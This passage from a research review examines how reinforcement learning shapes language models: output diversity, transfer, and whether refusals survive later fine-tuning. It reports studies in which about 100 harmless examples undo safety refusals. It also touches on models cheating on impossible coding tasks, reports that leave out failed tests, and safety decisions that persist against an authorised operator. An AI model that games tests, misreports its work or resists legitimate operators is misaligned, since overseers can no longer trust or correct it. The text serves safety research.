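| 0.2 | 000 in 63%, 111 in 20%, 222 in 14% |
| 0.1 | 000 in 97% |
| 0.01 | 000 in 99.6% |

The same tiny model can stay closer to the filtered model's variety, but then training barely improves its accuracy. The version that best covers all the correct sequences is right only about 39% of the time, up from 35% before training. The tiny model is limited because it can't look back at earlier tokens, as real language models can. But when Dymetman removed this limitation, training with low penalties still collapsed onto a single answer because of the early push towards correctness. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate penalty reduced the collapse substantially.

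Without a KL penalty, ordinary training also tends to reduce variety, because a common answer gains faster than a rare one with the same reward. In the example, the first answer starts at 10% and the second at 22%. Both are correct, but in the simple policy from the discussion of partial credit, the second's logit rises 2.2 times as fast. The binary reward neither requires nor reverses this narrowing.

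Ma and colleagues go further and state that every policy with the highest possible binary reward gives a single answer. Dymetman's example contradicts this, since the filtered model gives three answers and earns the maximum reward of 1. The theorem they rely on guarantees only that at least one of the best policies gives a single answer.

### A single best answer

A graded reward often scores one answer above all others. Dymetman notes that the only policy with the highest average reward is then the one that always gives that answer. Suppose a reward model scores the three correct answers at 1, 0.99 and 0.98. Without a KL penalty, the only optimal policy is to always give the first answer, even if the differences in score are just noise.

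A KL penalty softens the effect. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a lead of 0.01 multiplies an answer's relative probability by only about 1.1, so all three answers remain common. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the same lead multiplies it by about 22,000. Binary rewards therefore allow variety but don't preserve it, while graded rewards with a single best answer reduce variety more as the penalty weakens.

### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

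Researchers measure variety partly with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@100 is almost 100%. If training makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, its average pass@1 rises to 50% but its average pass@100 falls to 50%.

Dymetman cites several studies in which RLVR raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at large $k$, sometimes below the base model's level. He takes this to suggest that RLVR mostly concentrates a model on solutions it could already find, rather than creating new abilities.

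That conclusion may be too broad, because a model can score well on pass@k by luck when $k$ is large. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right answer 63% of the time. A base model's high score may therefore partly reflect lucky guesses.

The loss also depends on the training method. Dymetman cites work by Li and colleagues, who replaced the usual KL penalty with other measures of distance and improved both pass@1 and pass@k. The programming experiment by Ramasubramanian and colleagues also suggests this, since training with TailRL avoided the copying that GRPO and RLOO produced with the same graded reward.

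*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) points out that training directly on pass@k can't guarantee variety. A model that has learned one correct answer to a prompt passes by giving that answer $k$ times. The paper proposes using several possible reward functions instead of one, and crediting the model for its best attempt under each.

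Suppose a user wants either answer A or answer B, with equal probability, and the model succeeds if at least one of its two attempts is right. It succeeds half the time if it always gives A, but 75% of the time if it picks at random on each attempt. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that in cases like this, with two or more attempts, the only best policy is to choose each answer with equal probability. Each reward function in the proof is binary, so the variety comes from uncertainty about what the user wants, not from finer scores. However, the developer has to supply the range of possible reward functions, which may be difficult for real prompts.

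### Transfer to unfamiliar tasks

Useful skills can carry over to new tasks, just as cheating can. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six other datasets, which covered factual questions and complex reasoning. They compared binary rewards with RLCR and with their own method, RL-ARC, which also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. RL-ARC subtracts an extra penalty from the RLCR reward:

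$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} \lambda_1 (c_a - c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \lambda_2\, c_r^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $c_a$ is the model's confidence in its answer, $c_r$ is its confidence in its reasoning, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the size of the penalty. A correct answer gets the highest reward when the model is confident in both, and a wrong answer gets a larger penalty when the model is confident in its reasoning.

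On mathematics, binary rewards gave the highest accuracy for all three models, with gains of 11 to 26 percentage points over the untrained versions. These are the results on the other datasets, with calibration error in brackets:

| Model | Before training | Binary | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.5% (0.49) | 47.6% (0.50) | 46.0% (0.20) | 47.3% (0.16) |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.4% (0.34) | 47.2% (0.48) | 51.0% (0.22) | 51.6% (0.17) |
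| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 46.0% (0.44) | 40.5% (0.53) | 42.1% (0.28) | 43.3% (0.19) |

Binary training on mathematics helped Qwen2.5-7B on the other tasks but made Qwen3-8B and the Llama model worse. Graded rewards avoided nearly all of the loss in Qwen3-8B and some of it in the Llama model. Calibration improved in every case with graded rewards and worsened in every case with binary ones, though only slightly for Qwen2.5-7B.

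All the rewards in this experiment came from the same answer check, so a change of source doesn't explain the differences. But as in the HotpotQA experiment, the model also had to judge its own work under the graded rewards. That practice may have helped it on new tasks, regardless of how many values the reward could take. Damani and colleagues suggest that reasoning about uncertainty could be one reason RLCR's calibration carries over so well.

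Their results also show how much transfer depends on the rest of the training. Training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics marginally raised its accuracy on other subjects, with both binary rewards and RLCR. Fine-tuning it on 500 worked examples of analysing uncertainty before using RLCR gave the best calibration on those subjects, but its accuracy on them fell significantly.

There is less evidence on how preference rewards compare. Tao and colleagues ran the closest test, training models on easily checked problems and testing them on hard-to-check ones. The model trained with a verifier did slightly better than the one trained with a reward model. But the test problems were still mathematics, and the rewards differed in their source and in how finely they graded answers. A fuller test would train two copies of one model on the same prompts, one with a verifier and the other with a preference score,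 make both rewards binary or both graded, and then test the copies on other subjects.

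## Does aligned behaviour last once the reward stops?

Rewards usually stop when a developer releases a language model, but this can't make the learned behaviour fade if the weights stay fixed. A refusal learned in training is then as likely on the millionth identical request as on the first. Trained behaviour can still fail if someone trains the model further towards a different goal, or if the model is used in situations unlike those in training.

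Further training resembles counter-conditioning more than extinction. In extinction, an experimenter stops the shocks that used to follow a tone. In counter-conditioning, the experimenter also gives food after the tone, so the animal learns to associate it with something new. Fine-tuning similarly teaches new responses rather than just letting old ones fade. The comparison is loose, though, because harmless fine-tuning data contain none of the requests that the model learned to refuse, so the training can weaken refusals only if what the model learns from other prompts generalizes to those requests.

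### A hundred harmless examples

In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, and found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data weakened refusals too. In 2024, Qi and another team traced part of the problem to safety training that had mostly changed the first few words of a response. The same year, Ji and colleagues argued that further training tends to pull models back towards what they learned in pretraining, which uses far more data than safety training.

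Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how little harmless data it takes to make a model answer harmful requests. They gave some copies of two models extra training on refusals, then fine-tuned every copy on general instructions and answers. The table shows the share of harmful requests each copy answered. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them.

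| Model | Before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples | 100 with LoRA | 5,000 with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| With 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| With about 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| With 256 extra refusals | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
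| With about 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Extra safety training did not reliably make refusals more durable. After training on 256 extra refusals, the Llama model answered no harmful requests, but after further training on 100 harmless examples, it answered more harmful requests than the released version did. Choosing the training data carefully didn't prevent the loss either. When Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the Llama models still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

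However, the fine-tuning also lowered the released Llama model's score on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, which is little better than guessing. General damage to the model may therefore explain some of the lost refusals.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, found that the effect of fine-tuning on harmfulness varies greatly between models. A judge rated responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5 (most harmful). Full fine-tuning on 100 school arithmetic problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's rating from 1.24 to 3.42, not far below the 3.98 it reached after training on openly harmful data. The same problems raised Llama-3.2-3B's rating only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, the arithmetic problems and a set of dialogue summaries each left the Llama model at 1.10, which are exceptions to Springer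 and colleagues' conclusion that all fine-tuning increases harmfulness.

### The opening words of a refusal

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains shallow training mathematically. In supervised training, the push on the correct token's logit is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If a model gives 5% to the word that opens a refusal, the push there is 0.95. Once the response has begun "I can't help with", the model may give 98% to the next word, and the push is only 0.02.

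Training therefore concentrates on the opening of the response, and later training may remove the refusal by changing only that opening. The proof covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The factor $1 - p$ also appears in the policy gradient, so reinforcement learning doesn't automatically train refusals further into the response.

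Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model can still recognise harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts the final steps that turn recognition into refusal. They offer three pieces of evidence:

- **Fast recovery.** Ten refusal examples brought the share of harmful requests answered back to 0% after the 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after 5,000.
- **A fixed opening.** Starting each response with "I'm sorry" cut that share from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with about 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256.
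- **Copied activity.** Copying the last layer's activity from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned model restored 97% of its preference for refusing.

The copying experiment is weak evidence of where the damage is, because the last layer's activity almost completely determines the next word. The fixed opening is also weak evidence, since "I'm sorry" would lead many models to refuse even without safety training. Fast recovery is stronger evidence, but it needs a comparison with a model that never had safety training, which might also learn to refuse from ten examples.

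### A path that bends

Springer and colleagues explain the damage by the geometry of the weights. If $\theta^*$ stands for the aligned model's weights, a small change $\Delta\theta$ weakens a trained behaviour by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to a change in the weights in each direction. A few directions account for most of this sensitivity. In a model with billions of weights, training on an unrelated task should almost always miss them.

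That reasoning assumes a straight path. If $g$ is the gradient of the new task's loss at the start and $t$ is the amount of training, the weights actually move by about

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g.$$

Even if $g$ points away from the sensitive directions, the second term can bend the path towards them. The distance travelled in those directions then grows with $t^2$, and the damage grows with the square of that distance, or $t^4$. Damage of 0.001 after ten steps would become 0.016 after 20 and 0.256 after 40, which could look like a sudden failure.

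This law holds only early in training, and only if the path bends towards the sensitive directions. The experiments confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but they didn't test the fourth-power growth. The overlap between each model's weight changes and those directions mostly separated dangerous datasets from safer ones in full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA.

Guo and colleagues' measurements fit the theory only in part. They also found that sensitivity was concentrated, but safety training had reduced it about a hundredfold across most of the network. It rose again in the last layers during harmless fine-tuning, by a factor of 11 in one part of the final layer. (In Gauthier and colleagues' work, "alignment collapse" means something else, the problem with retrained reward models described earlier.)

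### Refusals after RLVR

Aligned behaviour usually changes less when the later training is RLVR rather than supervised fine-tuning. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four aligned models on mathematics and programming, using either supervised fine-tuning on solutions or GRPO with verifiable rewards. They then tested 15 aspects of the models' behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness, sycophancy and acceptance of shutdown.

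Supervised training changed the 60 results by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and RLVR changed them by 1.5. Eighteen results clearly shifted after supervised training, compared with three after RLVR. About as many results improved after supervised training as got worse. All three RLVR shifts occurred in Llama-3.1-8B, which resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes but made up more facts.

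Elcock and colleagues also added a KL penalty to supervised training in two of the models. The strongest penalty cut the average change from 4.7 points to 2.3, reducing improvements as well as damage.

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) report that RLVR left models no more harmful on average, while supervised training raised the rate of harmful answers by 25 percentage points. But both supervised models had 32 billion parameters, and most of the RLVR models had 7 billion. The fairest comparison is between three models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table shows how often they gave harmful answers to four sets of prompts.

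| Training | Mixed harmful requests | Hate speech | Physical safety | Harmful questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 6.7% | 16% | 10% |
| RLVR | 15.7% | 6.7% | 14% | 12% |
| Supervised (OpenThinker) | 27.5% | 5.6% | 35% | 33% |
| Supervised (s1.1) | 50.3% | 20.2% | 29% | 45% |

RLVR did some damage, though much less than supervised training overall. The rise from 9.9% to 15.7% on the mixed requests is unlikely to be due to chance, because that set has 1,000 prompts. The rise doesn't show in the average because some other models became safer after RLVR.

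Cho and colleagues also derive when safe conduct should survive. Let $s$ be the chance that a way of responding to a prompt is safe and $g$ the chance that it earns the reward. After long training with KL coefficient $\beta$, the average safety of responses to that prompt changes by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w = e^{g/\beta}.$$

The formula has the same form as the Price equation for traits that spread alongside reward. Under this formula, safety doesn't change if it is unrelated to success, whether the reward is binary or graded. However, the formula treats each prompt separately. Mathematics training contains no harmful requests, so any damage to safety must spread from mathematics prompts to harmful ones, and the formula leaves out this spread.

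The experiments on cheating suggest that rewards a model can exploit are more dangerous. Reasoning training in general may also reduce safety. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) cites several reports of reasoning models that were less safe than their base models when their training included no safety examples. Developers teach reasoning through worked solutions as well as reinforcement learning, so these reports don't show that RLVR was responsible.

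### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget when they learn a new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either demonstrations or GRPO with a binary reward and no KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than those trained on demonstrations.

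Two things could explain this. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, and it also learns from wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these on the science questions:

| Method | Trains on the model's own answers | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Reinforcement of correct answers only | Yes | No | Low |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No | High |
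| SimPO, a preference method | No | Yes | High |

Training on the model's own answers caused less forgetting because those answers were already fairly likely under the model, so they changed it less than answers from another source would. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

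In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues built a set of labels that were all correct and as close as possible to the original model's behaviour. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from staying close to the original model, not from the reward.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the benefit to training on the model's own answers, rather than to the KL penalty or the method of calculating advantages. It suggests that generating fresh samples at the start of each pass through the data may be enough. The effect isn't limited to verifiable rewards. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that PPO, a policy gradient method common in RLHF, largely preserved the values models had learned in supervised training, whereas DPO strongly amplified the stance favoured by the preference data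 when the model already leaned that way.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a binary reward, an idealised policy gradient ends at the fully successful policy closest to the starting model. If the network can represent any policy, this is Dymetman's filtered model. But they model training as a series of complete projections. Ordinary gradient steps favour common answers, so real training can end further from the starting model.

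When a graded reward has a single best answer, only a policy that always gives that answer earns the highest reward, however far it is from the base model. In Dymetman's example with five answers, a policy that always gives the first answer is more than three times as far from the base model as the filtered model is. If distance predicts forgetting, tiny differences in score between correct answers could make a model lose more of its earlier abilities. This is still a prediction, because Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models only with binary rewards and didn't test refusals.

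### Conduct in unfamiliar situations

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether rewarded conduct carries over to new settings. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. In one run, all of these conversations were about health.

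The health-trained model did better than a model with the same amount of ordinary training on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40 on programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. In a separate run, training on conversations that excluded health and science improved results on health tests.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then took a model trained on the full range of conversations and fine-tuned it to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. Its scores on alignment tests fell less than a baseline model's and stayed higher. This is the closest result to a direct test of durability, but they note that the source of the extra durability needs further work.

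### Persistence with the wrong task

Behaviour can also last when it should change. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took moments from recorded tasks and kept the history and current observation, but replaced the task description with one that made the recorded next action wrong. For example, the recording might show an agent choosing a blue product, while the new instructions asked for a red one. The researchers counted how often a model still took the old action.

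Most of their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but they also trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO:

| Environment | Before training | After supervised training | After GRPO | After GRPO with swapped tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 1.4% | 21.1% | 12.6% | 8.6% |
| Science experiments | 0.5% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Online shopping | 10.0% | 8.6% | 34.8% | 28.4% |

GRPO made the model more likely to continue with the old action in all three environments. In shopping, the increase was much larger than with supervised training, though the two methods ran for different numbers of updates. One likely reason is that the history nearly always fits the task in training, so a model can often choose well from the history alone. After GRPO, the model also attended less to the words of the task description.

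The last column shows a partial remedy. Liu and colleagues copied some of the model's unsuccessful responses, placed them under a similar but different task, and penalised them there too. This made the model less likely to persist with the old action and raised its success on unfamiliar household tasks from 47% to 59%.

*Alignment Inertia* (2026) reports that some decisions learned in safety training persisted despite a legitimate operator's instructions, and that further fine-tuning with LoRA sometimes made them harder to change. A model can therefore lose its refusals after 100 harmless examples and still be too rigid when an authorised person asks it to change its behaviour.

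### A test of durability

No experiment found so far compares how long conduct lasts after training with binary, graded and intermittent rewards. Such a test needs a behaviour that a program can score both ways, so that the source of the reward stays the same. For example, a model could run a set of tests on some code and write a report that has to name every failed test. If four tests failed, three groups of models could receive these rewards:

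| Reward | Names three failures | Names all four |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 1 |
| Graded | 0.75 | 1 |
| Intermittent | 0 | 1 in a random half of cases, otherwise 0 |

To make rewards intermittent, the experimenter would need to withhold them from individual reports, since withholding them from a whole GRPO group would only skip an update.

All groups must start the next stage with the behaviour at equal strength, and a near-perfect score can't show that. Suppose later training lowers the log-odds of a full report, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 3 in every model:

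| Full reports before | Full reports after |
|---|---|
| 90% | 31% |
| 99% | 83% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

A test with a few hundred prompts can barely distinguish 99% aligned behaviour from 99.9%, but the difference matters a great deal later. Guo and colleagues' Llama models trained on 256 and about 10,000 extra refusals both started at 0% harmful answers, but were 26 points apart after 100 examples. Stopping each group's training at about 90% would be safer, because differences in strength are visible there.

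The intermittent group would probably need more updates to reach 90%, and might move further from the original model on the way. A second binary group could train at a lower learning rate, so that it needs as many updates as the intermittent group. The experimenter should also record each model's KL divergence from the original.

Every model would then go through the same later training, much as Nevin disrupted pecking in the same way whatever its reward history. One copy of each model could train on harmless instructions, another on programming with no reward for reports, and a third could be rewarded for short reports that leave out failures. Only the third kind of training is counter-conditioning in the strict sense. A fourth copy, with its weights fixed, would show how well the behaviour holds up in unfamiliar tasks without later training.

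The experimenter would measure how often each model reports in full throughout, then count how many examples it needs to relearn the behaviour, compared with a model that never learned it. The experimenter would also ask for a report that gives only the number of failures, to see whether the model still lists every failed test when that isn't wanted.

Each group would need more than one run. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, an experiment needs about 16 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level.

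If the intermittent group kept reporting failures the longest, networks would show something like the partial reinforcement extinction effect, which the mathematics of policy gradients doesn't predict. If all the groups declined at the same rate, the type of reward would matter only by affecting how strongly a behaviour is trained and how much the model changes. The graded group might also decline differently, leaving out one failure instead of all four, because its training had rewarded nearly complete reports. The experimenter should therefore measure the share of failures named as well as the share of full reports.
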